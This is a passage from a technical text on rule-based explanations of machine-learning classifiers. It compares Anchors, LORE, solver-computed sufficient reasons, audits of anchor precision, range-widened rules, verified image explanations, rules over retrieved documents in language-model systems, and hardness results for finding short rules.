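The bound on the overlap requires one distribution D for both rules. For text, however, Anchors tests each rule on altered copies of the review it explains. The earlier example classifier requires both "very" and "good" for a positive label. For a review with five occurrences of "very", the anchor is "good → positive". The review "The food is good" is negative. Replacing its words with UNK can never add a "very", so all its altered copies are negative too, and every possible rule has a precision of 1. A program that has to name at least one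 word may return "good → negative". The two rules then make opposite predictions for every review that contains "good".

For tables, the problem arises when the program assembles rows from different records. In the earlier example of a classifier that refuses only people with a = 1 and b = 1, the rule "a = 1 → approve" passes with a precision of 0.97 on assembled rows. For a person with both features, the anchor is "a = 1, b = 1 → refuse", with a precision of 1. Among real people, 98% of those who satisfy the first rule also satisfy the second. This overlap is about ten times what the bound would allow if both precisions held for real people.

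LORE has no common distribution either, since it generates a neighbourhood for each input. It also fits a new tree each time, so its rules for different inputs can conflict. Rules from the same tree can't conflict, because every input follows exactly one path. REASONX avoids such conflicts between its factual rules when it takes them all from one tree for the whole dataset, but the user then has to accept that tree's mistakes.

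Ribeiro and colleagues' second reason, the selection procedure, applies only to someone who wants an overview of the model and can choose which anchors to look at. A bank, for example, can't withhold an applicant's explanation because it overlaps with another customer's.

If rules conflict, "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" proposes alerting the user, suggesting further investigation and perhaps raising τ. The alert is easy to implement because checking which stored rules apply to a new input takes no queries to f, and a single query shows which of the conflicting rules is wrong there. Raising τ helps when both rules refer to the same D, but it makes the rules longer and reduces their coverage. It does little to resolve the conflict between the two rules about "good", because at τ = 0.99 the first still passes if the review contains "very" seven times, and the second passes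 at any threshold.

### Rules with no exceptions on past data

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, rule out conflicts on a given dataset by requiring each rule to be globally consistent, which means that f gives the same prediction to every record in the dataset that satisfies the rule. This amounts to setting τ = 1 with the dataset as D. The bound on the overlap is then zero, so no record in the dataset can satisfy two rules with opposite predictions.

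Their application is credit risk, where applicants may compare explanations. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes the complaint that such rules prevent, from a rejected applicant who finds someone who met the same conditions and got the loan. One of the paper's rules, which included a limit of 63 on an external risk score, covered 700 people (7.1% of the data), and the model made the same prediction for all of them.

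A rule with no exceptions among the 700 people who satisfy it can still fail for the next applicant. If those people were a fresh random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.43% of future matches would be exceptions. For a rule that only 20 people satisfy, the limit is about 14%. Both figures are too optimistic, because the search chose the rule for having no exceptions among these same people.

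Globally consistent rules can also be hard to find, as *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) points out. A single exception disqualifies a rule, so the search may have to add conditions until the rule covers few records. The paper therefore proposes q-consistency, a relaxed version that tolerates some exceptions but allows rules to conflict again.

*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) keeps the strict requirement and uses counterfactual examples to meet it. An altered input that satisfies all of a rule's conditions but gets a different class is an exception, so the rule needs another condition. Two of the paper's three algorithms returned only globally consistent rules. In one of these two, 12.4% of the rules contained unnecessary conditions, while none of the other's did.

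## Rules that hold without exception

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, extends global consistency from one dataset to all possible inputs. It is a set of feature values of x such that f returns the class f(x) for every possible input with those values. Researchers usually require it to be minimal, which means that if any one value is removed, f assigns a different class to some input with the remaining values.

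An anchor may have a few exceptions, and its precision depends on the perturbation distribution D. A sufficient reason has a precision of 1 under every D, so there is no need to choose a distribution. For the bank that requires both a mortgage and home insurance, "has a mortgage" is an anchor if D resembles past applicants, but the sufficient reason always includes the insurance. Sufficient reasons also can't contradict each other.

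Sampling can prove that a rule has no exceptions only if it covers every input that satisfies the rule. With 30 yes-or-no features, a rule with five conditions leaves about 34 million such inputs, and a single continuous feature makes the number infinite. A proof therefore has to use the inner workings of the classifier f, which Anchors and LORE don't use.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

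A solver is a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used one to compute sufficient reasons. An earlier approach by Shih, Choi and Darwiche translated the whole classifier into a form from which a program can read off all sufficient reasons, but that form can become exponentially large. The solver finds one reason at a time:

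1. Translate f into constraints that relate its inputs to its output.
2. Start with a rule that lists every feature value of x.
3. Remove one value from the rule and ask the solver for an input that satisfies the remaining conditions but gets a different class.
4. If the solver finds such a counterexample, put the value back. If it proves that none exists, leave the value out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 once for each of the other values.

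The same researchers extended the method to boosted trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). Their example is a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, each tree asks one question, and the class with the highest score wins:

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
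| bird | feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| bug | six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| fish | fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| mammal | milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| reptile | venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

Each row becomes two constraints, such as "if there is a tail, the amphibian score is −0.0547". Suppose x is a bear, which the model classifies as a mammal. The program first removes the condition "no feathers". Feathers would raise the bird score to 0.2853, still below the mammal score of 0.3615, so the solver finds no counterexample and the condition stays out. Next the program removes "milk". The solver returns an animal with feathers and no milk, which the model classifies as a bird, so the program puts "milk" back. None of the other scores can reach 0.3615, so the program drops the remaining conditions, leaving "milk → mammal" as the sufficient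 reason.

Neural networks need a different translation. In a common type of network, each neuron computes a weighted sum y and outputs y if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, write y as u − s, where neither u nor s may be negative, and add a yes-or-no variable that forces one of them to be zero. The neuron's output is then u. For example, if y = −3, then u = 0 and s = 3. The constraints are simple, but each neuron adds one such variable, and the solver may have to try many combinations of their values. A linear classifier needs none, so the solver can check it quickly.

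The resulting rule is minimal, but another sufficient reason may be shorter. In the loan model with eight possible applicants, suppose an applicant has high savings, high income and low debt. If the program tries to remove "high savings" first, it can, because income and debt are enough. It then can't remove either of those, so it returns "high income, low debt", although "high savings" alone would have sufficed. A different order would have produced the shorter rule. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is considerably harder and can take exponentially many calls to the solver.

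### Two audits of Anchors

Checking an existing rule takes a single call to the solver, which looks for an input that satisfies the rule but gets another class. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for anchors on five datasets. They trained boosted trees on each, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and generated an anchor for every distinct record. The table divides the anchors into those with at least one counterexample, those with no counterexample but an unnecessary condition, and those that were minimal sufficient reasons:

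| Dataset | Distinct records | With a counterexample | Unnecessary condition | Minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| rcdv | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On four of the five datasets, most anchors had at least one exception. The lending model was evidently simple, since its sufficient reasons averaged only 1.4 conditions.

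The audit also treated the features that LIME selected as a rule, and found counterexamples for 24.0% of these rules on lending and 61.3% to 94.1% on the other datasets. LIME therefore did better than Anchors on every dataset except lending. Ignatiev and colleagues found this surprising, but the comparison was uneven. LIME's user must specify how many features it selects, and they set this number to the length of a known sufficient reason for the same record. On the german data, that averaged nine features, compared with 2.2 conditions in an anchor, and a longer rule has fewer chances to fail.

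A single counterexample does not show how often a rule fails. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, also from 2019, by Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, estimated how often an anchor holds by dividing the number of inputs that satisfy it and get the class f(x) by the number of all inputs that satisfy it. The black boxes were binarized neural networks, in which every weight and neuron output is either −1 or 1, so a formula in true-or-false logic can describe the whole network. For the adult data, this formula had about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses.

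Such a formula has too many solutions to count one by one, so the researchers estimated the number with a program that adds random constraints, each removing about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to count. If 13 solutions are left after 20 constraints, the estimate is 13 · 2²⁰, or about 13.6 million.

They examined anchors for 300 random inputs per dataset, with τ at 0.95. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three datasets. The counts were lower:

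| Dataset | Average gap, all combinations of values | Average gap, inputs near x |
|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism (rcdv) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the adult data, then, an average anchor was right for only about 65% of the possible inputs it covered, not 99%.

Narodytska and colleagues describe their method as rigorous, with guaranteed error bounds, but the bounds they used were loose. At the program's default settings, each count may be wrong by a factor of 1.8, with a 20% chance of a larger error. A precision calculated from two counts could then be off by a factor of 3.24, so the guarantee alone would not rule out a true precision of 0.99 when the measured value is 0.65. The better evidence for the result comes from earlier tests, in which the typical error was about 4%, much less than most of the gaps. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized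 Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a faster counter that handles these networks directly and produces a certificate that a separate program can check.

### Which claim the audits tested

Ribeiro and colleagues promise high precision under D, but the solver audit tested the stricter claim that a rule has no exceptions. An anchor with a precision of 0.99 under D is as precise as they promise, but it counts among the 99.7% on the german data if a single exception exists, however unlikely that input is.

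The counting audit comes closer to testing what Anchors promises, because it measured precision, but it used a different distribution. Narodytska and colleagues state that their fraction is exactly the precision of the anchor. This is true only if D makes every combination of values equally likely, but the D that Anchors uses for tables comes from real records. Restricting the count to inputs near x helps less than one might expect, because a neighbour could differ from x in up to half of the features outside the rule, and most differ in half or nearly half. With ten free features that take four values each, three quarters of the neighbours differ from x in exactly five features.

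The animal model shows how much the two distributions can differ. For a pit viper, which the model classifies as a reptile, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins → reptile". The model doesn't test for hair or teeth, so the rule fixes the results of only two of its seven tests. The other five results can combine in 32 ways, and the model predicts "reptile" for just three of them, which gives the rule a precision of 9% if all combinations are equally likely. Most of the exceptions are animals that don't exist, such as a six-legged creature with feathers and a backbone, but the toad, which is in the dataset, is also an exception.

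Neither audit measured precision under D, the distribution that Anchors uses. The closest test is the simulation in the 2018 Anchors paper, where average precision on held-out records was close to 95% or higher. That simulation used different black boxes, but its results are compatible in principle with those of the audits, because Anchors can be reliable for the people a bank normally sees and still fail for many of the combinations of values that someone could type into the form. D does not appear in the printed rule, though, so a reader who takes "if … then" literally will expect the rule to hold for those combinations as well.

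A rule that holds without exception can include conditions needed only for animals that don't exist. For the pit viper, the solver's rule is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail → reptile". It needs the condition on legs only because the solver's search includes animals with both a backbone and six legs. A user can make that condition unnecessary by adding a constraint that excludes such animals. The formula in the counting audit could include constraints of this kind. But someone has to write them, and if one wrongly excludes a real case, the rule may fail for that case.

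### Longer rules and longer running times

Ignatiev and colleagues also repaired the anchors that had counterexamples. The repair starts from all the features of x and tries to remove those outside the anchor first, so that the final rule keeps as much of the anchor as possible. These are the average lengths and running times, where "minimal" means the result of removing one condition at a time:

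| Dataset | Conditions: anchor | Conditions: minimal | Conditions: shortest | Seconds: anchor | Seconds: minimal repair | Seconds: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| lending | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| rcdv | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| compas | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| german | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 0.39 | 8.26 | 63.02 |

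For boosted trees of this size, running time is rarely an obstacle. The repair took less than half a second on four datasets and longer only on the german data, which have 21 features. The length of the repaired rules is a bigger problem. On german, even the shortest sufficient reason had almost three times as many conditions as an anchor, and Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, consider such explanations often too large to be practical.

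Rules become shorter when a few exceptions are allowed. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) proposes rules that reach a stated precision and would fall below it if any single condition were removed. It measures precision by model counting for binarized networks and by random sampling for random forests. In preliminary tests, the two methods gave similar results for thresholds up to 0.97, so the extra computation that counting requires may add little at those thresholds.

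The need for access to the model's internals is a stricter limit than computing time. A bank can give its own auditor the trees or the network's weights, but a rejected applicant or an outside researcher usually has only the predictions. They could compute a sufficient reason for a surrogate g instead, but the proof would then apply to g, not f.

### From single values to ranges

An ordinary sufficient reason fixes each feature at its exact value in x. The pit viper's rule therefore requires an animal with no legs, although the model checks only whether the animal has six. For continuous features, exact values can make the rule almost useless. A medical rule for patients who are exactly 56 years old and 180 cm tall applies to hardly anyone, so Rocha Filho and colleagues widen each value into a range while still allowing no exceptions.

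An earlier method by Izza and co-authors extended each range in small increments and checked after each one whether the prediction still held. Small increments require many checks, while large ones can overshoot the limit and leave the range too narrow. The new method, Onestep, uses the solver to directly find the nearest value at which the class can change, and ends the range just before it. It then repeats this for the next feature, letting the first vary within its new range.

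Relaxing the limit on the first feature can leave little room to relax the others. Suppose f approves an application if a + b ≥ 1, both features lie between 0 and 1, and x has a = 0.8 and b = 0.8. With b fixed at 0.8, Onestep can lower the limit for a to 0.2. But b must then stay at 0.8 or above, because a might be as low as 0.2. The rule "a ≥ 0.2, b ≥ 0.8" covers 0.8 · 0.2 = 16% of the input space.

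A second method, Twostep, therefore extends each range only part of the way in a first pass, then fully in a second. If the first pass extends each range halfway, the resulting rule here is "a ≥ 0.35, b ≥ 0.65", which covers about 23%. The maximum for any rule of this form is 25%.

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets, with a linear classifier and a small neural network for each. The table gives the average number of records that a rule covered on six of them, with Twostep going a quarter of the way in its first pass:

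| Dataset | Features | Records | Linear, Onestep | Linear, Twostep | Network, Onestep | Network, Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood donation | 4 | 748 | 519.92 | 520.85 | 149.55 | 157.78 |
| banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 36.03 | 49.60 | 25.15 | 33.34 |
| diabetes | 8 | 768 | 12.07 | 15.52 | 7.42 | 8.90 |
| glass | 9 | 214 | 24.66 | 26.19 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
| wine | 13 | 178 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
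| ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement in coverage of up to 72.60%, comes from the network on the glass data, where the average rule went from covering 1.46 records to 2.52. The percentage was smaller on the banknotes, but each rule gained at least eight records. With 13 or more features, most rules covered hardly any records besides x, even after widening. Real records are sparse when there are many features, so these rules may still cover a fair number of possible inputs close to x. As a guide to other cases in the data, though, they are nearly as narrow as a list of all of x's feature values.

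The running times were short. Onestep took at most 0.1 seconds on average for the linear classifiers and 1.9 seconds for the networks, and Twostep took up to 0.15 and 5 seconds. But each network had only one hidden layer, with as many neurons as the data had features.

### Verified explanations for images

Image classifiers have far more inputs, which makes exact methods slow. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by proving a narrower property. The user of their method, ViTaX, names one dangerous confusion, such as mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score of the dangerous class. It then searches for the longest list of top-ranked pixels for which it can prove that changing all of them by up to ε will not switch the network's prediction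 to that class.

A sufficient reason fixes the chosen features and lets all the others vary. ViTaX does nearly the reverse. It fixes the other pixels, lets the chosen ones vary by a limited amount, and considers only one alternative class. This guarantees that the prediction survives a certain attack, but not that the chosen pixels are enough for the prediction.

Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with a version of Anchors that they had adapted to their task and with VeriX, an exact method that looks for pixels sufficient against every other class. They used 100 images each of handwritten digits and traffic signs. To measure stability, they kept the chosen pixels, replaced the rest with pixels from images of the dangerous class, and counted how often the network did not switch to that class:

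| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Digits: stability | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds | Signs: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors (adapted) | 42 | 4 | 0.94 | 75 | 9 | 0.56 |
| VeriX | 472 | 700 | 0.99 | 765 | 1,536 | 0.93 |
| ViTaX | 121 | 12 | 0.97 | 31 | 47 | 0.70 |

VeriX was the most stable of the three, but it took about 12 minutes per digit and 26 minutes per sign, and it kept 472 of a digit's 784 pixels. A viewer learns little from an explanation that includes most of the image. Anchors was much faster and kept far fewer pixels. But on the signs, the network switched to the dangerous class in 44% of trials, so the anchor's precision on these altered images was at most 0.56.

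ViTaX scored highest on the paper's main measure, called fidelity, with 0.56 on digits and 0.78 on signs, compared with 0.11 and 0.57 for Anchors. Fidelity is higher when an attacker's changes to the selected pixels push the network towards the dangerous class. ViTaX selects pixels for this property, while Anchors selects pixels that hold the prediction in place, so the lower score does not mean that Anchors failed at its own task.

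### Rules about retrieved documents

A program can still find rules without exceptions for a black box if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* for language models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. Each document is a feature that is either present or absent. The user supplies a test O for the output, such as whether the answer recommends an ineffective treatment.

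Let S be the set of retrieved documents and R the documents named in a rule. A retention rule holds if the output passes the test for every selection that includes R:

O(f(T)) = 1 for every T with R ⊆ T ⊆ S

An omission rule requires the same of every selection that leaves out all of R. In the paper's example, a clinic's system retrieves three documents about Long COVID and recommends calcium supplements, an ineffective treatment. The retention rule "if document 2 is present, the answer is an ineffective treatment" holds for all four selections that contain document 2, so the clinic knows to inspect that document.

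Three documents allow eight selections, ten allow 1,024, and twenty allow over a million. Testing each selection takes a call to the language model, so Rorseth and colleagues skip those that can no longer affect which rules hold. Suppose the model recommends an ineffective treatment when given all three documents, documents 1 and 2, or documents 2 and 3, but an effective one when given documents 1 and 3. This last result rules out any retention rule that names only document 1, only document 3, or only those two. The rule about document 2 alone remains open, and one more call determines whether it holds, for a total of five calls instead of eight. If the model recommended the ineffective treatment every time, all eight calls would be necessary.

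Unlike anchors, these rules allow no exceptions, but they cover only selections from the documents retrieved for one question. Rorseth and colleagues introduce the idea with a rule that a certain document always leads to an unsafe recommendation, which claims more than their definition supports. The same document might not lead to an unsafe recommendation if the system also retrieved a newer study. Language models also often choose words partly at random, so the same selection can produce a different answer on the next call. Where the test O is itself a language model, its result can vary too. A rule that held for every selection once may therefore have an exception when someone repeats the check.

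## When no short rule is enough

The 2018 Anchors paper includes a prediction for which the method returns a nearly useless rule. A classifier for the adult data gave a blue-collar worker a probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000 a year, which put him barely in the high-income class. His record has twelve features, and the anchor fixes nine of them:

- country = United States, race = white, sex = male, 28 < age ≤ 37, education = high school, occupation = blue-collar, marital status = married, relationship = husband, capital loss = low → more than $50,000

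Almost any change to this record changes the prediction, so a rule that keeps the prediction the same has to fix nearly every feature. A reader can infer that the man is close to the decision boundary, but the rule applies to hardly anyone else, and it doesn't show which of the nine features helped him and which counted against him. Two of the conditions would be unnecessary for real people, since husbands in these records are male and married. The search may have kept them because D can combine "husband" with the rest of an unmarried woman's record.

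Ribeiro and colleagues expect long anchors near the decision boundary and for very rare classes. They suggest that LIME may be preferable in these cases because its weights give some insight into the model, although readers can apply them too widely. But some classifiers have no short anchor for any input, however far it is from the boundary.

### Parity

Suppose D sets each of n binary features by an independent fair coin flip, and f returns 1 if the number of ones is odd. Changing any one feature changes the class. If a rule leaves a feature free, the inputs that satisfy the rule form pairs that differ only in that feature, and each pair has one input of each class. The rule's precision is therefore exactly 0.5, however many other features it fixes. Only the rule that fixes every feature of the input is an anchor, and its coverage is 2⁻ⁿ.

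These precisions don't guide a greedy search, because all candidates tie at 0.5 until the last round. At a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 600 queries per candidate before it can stop comparing them, even with the optimistic bounds given by β = ln 20.

Feature weights don't explain parity any better. A linear model fitted to inputs from this D gives every feature a weight of zero, because no feature on its own makes either class more likely. Parity can be described briefly as "the number of ones is odd", but neither a rule nor a list of weights can express it.

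### A vote of 101 features

Now let f return 1 if at least 51 of 101 features are 1, and let x be all ones. A rule without exceptions has to fix at least 51 features.

For a rule with exceptions, suppose k ones are fixed and the other 101 − k features are free. The number of ones among the free features has a mean of (101 − k)/2 and a standard deviation of √(101 − k)/2. The prediction stays positive if this number is at least 51 − k. Treating the distribution as normal, we can put the cut-off halfway between 50 − k and 51 − k, which is k/2 below the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

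prec ≈ Φ( k / √(101 − k) )

where Φ(s) is the probability that a normal variable is at most s standard deviations above its mean. Φ reaches 0.95 at s = 1.645. With k = 15, s is 1.617 and the precision is 0.947, just too low. With k = 16, s is 1.735 and the precision is 0.959. The shortest anchor therefore has 16 conditions, and its coverage is 2⁻¹⁶, or one input in 65,536.

With n features in place of 101, k is small compared with n, so the number of conditions is roughly 1.645 · √n:

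| Features | Conditions for certainty | Conditions for 95% precision | Coverage of the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 5 | 2⁻⁵ |
| 101 | 51 | 16 | 2⁻¹⁶ |
| 1,001 | 501 | 51 | 2⁻⁵¹ |
| 10,001 | 5,001 | 164 | 2⁻¹⁶⁴ |

Allowing exceptions makes the rule much shorter. With 10,001 features, a rule that fails once in a million inputs needs about 465 conditions instead of 5,001. Subercaseaux and colleagues point out more generally that, for linear models, a rule with precision 0.999999 can be arbitrarily shorter than the shortest rule without exceptions. But 16 conditions are still too many to be useful, and multiplying the number of features by 100 multiplies the number of conditions by about 10.

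The length of these anchors does not depend on how close the input is to the decision boundary. An input with 51 ones is as close as possible, yet any 16 of its ones form an anchor with the same precision as 16 ones from an input with 101 ones. The input with 101 ones has about 1.6 · 10¹⁸ such anchors, all equally good.

Weights suit this classifier much better. They are all equal, so the sentence "every feature has one vote, and 51 votes win" can replace the chart. If many small contributions differ in size, the weights are still correct but the chart is long. LIME would then cut it to a fixed number of features, and a chart of ten bars would omit 91 of the 101.

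Short rules work well when a few features dominate the prediction, even if there are many features in total. Suppose one feature has 21 votes, 100 others have one vote each, and 61 votes win. If the 21-vote feature is fixed at 1, at least 40 of the other 100 need to be 1, which happens with probability 0.98. That single condition is therefore an anchor with a coverage of one half.

### A short rule that the search misses

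The parity and voting examples have no short anchor to find. A search can also return a long rule because it missed a shorter one. Suppose an input has 20 fair bits and f checks the parity of only two of them. The rule that fixes both has precision 1 and coverage of one quarter, but fixing either alone leaves the precision at 0.5, the same as fixing any one of the 18 irrelevant bits.

A beam search that keeps ten of the 20 single conditions must then choose them at random. It has a 24% chance of dropping both relevant ones, and otherwise forms the right pair in the next round. If f checks the parity of three features, the chance of forming the right triple by the third round is about 15%. The search may still find all three conditions later, but the rule will then include unnecessary ones. A reader can't tell from an eight-condition rule whether the model is complicated or the search made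 poor random choices.

### How hard the search can be

A better algorithm would help with such cases, but any algorithm is limited in what it can guarantee. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers built from the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which neural networks can imitate. They asked whether a given input has a rule of at most k conditions with precision at least τ when D consists of independent fair bits. For 0.5 ≤ τ < 1, this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which they describe as beyond the scope of conventional computing.

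The problem is difficult both because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features and because calculating the exact precision of even one rule means counting exponentially many inputs. Sampling largely removes the second difficulty. A program that only has to distinguish a precision of at least τ from one below τ − 0.05 can do so correctly with a probability of at least two thirds using 879 random inputs, and more samples make it more reliable.

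Choosing among rules remains hard even then. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a rule whose length is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, where d is the number of features and α is any constant above 0. A rule that lists every feature is already within a factor of d, so no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than that for every classifier.

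The proof encodes a logic problem in the classifier. Suppose a formula has 20 true-or-false variables and nobody knows whether any assignment makes it true. Nine bits represent each variable, which counts as true only if all nine are 1. The input also has 10,000 extra bits. The classifier f returns 1 if the formula is true or if all 10,000 extra bits are 1, and the input x is all ones.

If some assignment makes the formula true, there is an anchor with at most 180 conditions, which fixes the nine bits of every variable that has to be true. Each remaining variable is true only if its nine random bits are all 1, which has probability 1/512. The probability that all of them are false, as required, is therefore at least 1 − 20/512 = 0.96. If no assignment makes the formula true, f returns 1 only when all 10,000 further bits are 1, so the shortest anchor has 10,000 conditions. An algorithm that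 could reliably tell these two lengths apart could therefore determine whether the formula can be made true. We could try every assignment of 20 variables, but the same construction works for formulas with thousands, where that is infeasible.

A bank's classifier is unlikely to contain such a puzzle. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case and that people regularly solve many problems that are hard in this sense. Their heuristic for neural networks, from *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), found small sets of relevant inputs for several image classifiers. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every classifier, but a method can still work well on ordinary ones.

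In *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, Kozachinskiy (2023) proved that even for a model as simple as a decision tree, it is NP-hard to tell whether a very short and very precise rule exists or whether every moderately precise rule needs almost all the features. Restricting the search to short rules does not help enough, because there are about 8 · 10¹² ways to choose five features out of 1,000. Koriche and Bounia report that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can in general avoid such growth by making its running time exponential only in the length of the rule.

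Even removing every unnecessary condition from a rule can be hard. For a decision tree and a rule without exceptions, dropping one condition at a time does this quickly. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that finding a rule with no smaller valid rule inside it becomes hard once exceptions are allowed. One reason is that dropping a condition can raise precision. Suppose f approves people whose two features are equal, and each feature is independently 1 for 10% of people and 0 for the rest. For someone with two ones, the rule that fixes both features has precision 1, a rule that fixes only one has precision 0.1, and the empty rule has precision 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. At τ = 0.8 the empty rule is valid, but a program that drops one condition at a time would never reach it, because both one-condition rules fall below τ.

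The same paper identifies kinds of tree for which the problem is easier, including monotone trees, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive prediction into a negative one.

### Guarantees for most inputs

A guarantee is possible if it is allowed to fail for some inputs. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for any black box when the inputs to be explained are strings of uniformly random bits. Like LORE, it takes its rule from the path that x follows through a decision tree that approximates f. But it computes only that path, which takes exponentially less work than building the whole tree.

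Such a guarantee holds for most inputs but not all, because the tree's disagreements with f can be concentrated in some of its leaves. Suppose the tree disagrees with f on 0.5% of all inputs. The average disagreement across its leaves, weighted by how many inputs reach each one, is also 0.5%, so at most a tenth of inputs can end in leaves where the disagreement exceeds 5%. For any other input x, the path to its leaf is a rule with precision of at least 0.95, provided the tree and f agree on x.

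The length of these rules depends on the average length of the shortest sufficient reason for f. If most inputs have a short sufficient reason, the algorithm is fast and its rules are reasonably short, though they can be longer than the shortest possible. For the majority vote of 101 features, every sufficient reason has at least 51 conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee short rules.

Koriche and Bounia average over inputs differently. They look for one set K of at most k features for the whole classifier, and measure it by the probability that f gives the same class to a random x and to a random z that agrees with x on K. Adding a feature to K never lowers this probability, whereas adding a condition to a rule for one input can lower the rule's precision.

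Their algorithm writes f as a sum of terms, one or more for each group of features, and queries f to find the large ones. For the parity of two features out of 20, the terms for single features are zero and the term for the pair is as large as possible, so the algorithm can find the pair, which Anchors may miss. With high probability, it returns a set whose score is within ε of the best. The features must be independent, and each must have a finite number of values, all with nonzero probability.

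Koriche and Bounia call the problem tractable because the running time is polynomial in the number of features when k, ε and the number of values per feature are fixed. It is also polynomial in (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. For yes-or-no features and ε = 0.1, this quantity rises from 216,000 at k = 3 to 10 billion at k = 5. In their experiments on neural networks, the algorithm found the best set more often than greedy search did, especially for larger k.

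However, the features that are best on average may be the wrong ones for a particular person. In the loan model with eight possible applicants, the bank approves anyone with high savings, or with both high income and low debt. The pair "savings, income" scores 0.875 and "income, debt" only 0.625, so an auditor might want the first pair. But for the applicant with high income, low debt and low savings, fixing savings and income gives a precision of 0.5, while fixing income and debt gives 1.

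### Health records and star clusters

In practice, data with many features often produce short anchors. Duell (2021), in *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, trained boosted trees on synthetic cancer records to predict whether lung-cancer patients had died. For a 75-year-old man whose record had 24 features, the anchor had one condition, about whether the cancer had spread from the primary tumour. Its precision was 0.96 and its coverage was 0.22. This resembles the vote in which one feature has 21 votes, but it is a single example. The classifier was also right for only 78% of patients, so the rule is better evidence about the model than about the disease.

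The same is true of text when a few words express most of the sentiment. The anchors for Llama's labels of film reviews averaged only four to five words. For images, Anchors uses superpixels partly because they reduce thousands of pixels to a manageable number of features.

Long anchors can occur with very few features. Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, trained 1,000 boosted trees on simulated globular clusters, which are dense groups of old stars, to predict which ones contain such a black hole. They then applied the model to real clusters in the Milky Way, each described by six features. These are some of the clusters for which it predicted a black hole:

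| Cluster | Predicted probability | Conditions in the anchor | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGC 6401 | 0.5381 | 6 | 0.969 | 0.019 |
| NGC 6342 | 0.9288 | 4 | 0.870 | 0.074 |
| NGC 5986 | 0.9954 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| NGC 2298 | 0.9955 | 6 | 0.992 | 0.019 |
| NGC 6333 | 0.9996 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.037 |
| Pal 6 | 0.9998 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.019 |

Pasquato and colleagues warn that anchors can become complex near the decision boundary, and NGC 6401 fits this, since its rule restricts all six features. But the rule for Pal 6 also restricts all six, and Pal 6 is one of the model's most confident predictions. A long anchor is therefore weak evidence that an input is near the boundary, and the predicted probability is better evidence when f provides one. The rule for NGC 5986 has half as many conditions as the one for Pal 6 but covers fewer clusters.

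Some of this length comes from the predicates Anchors may use. Pasquato and colleagues also trained CORELS, which produces a short list of rules that serves as the classifier. Its rule for a black hole has four conditions: the cluster's relaxation time is below 2 billion years, its half-mass radius is below 3 parsecs, it is more than 10,000 times as luminous as the Sun, and its core radius is more than a fifth of its half-mass radius. All the clusters in the table satisfy this rule. The last condition compares two features, which an anchor cannot do if each of its predicates restricts only one radius.

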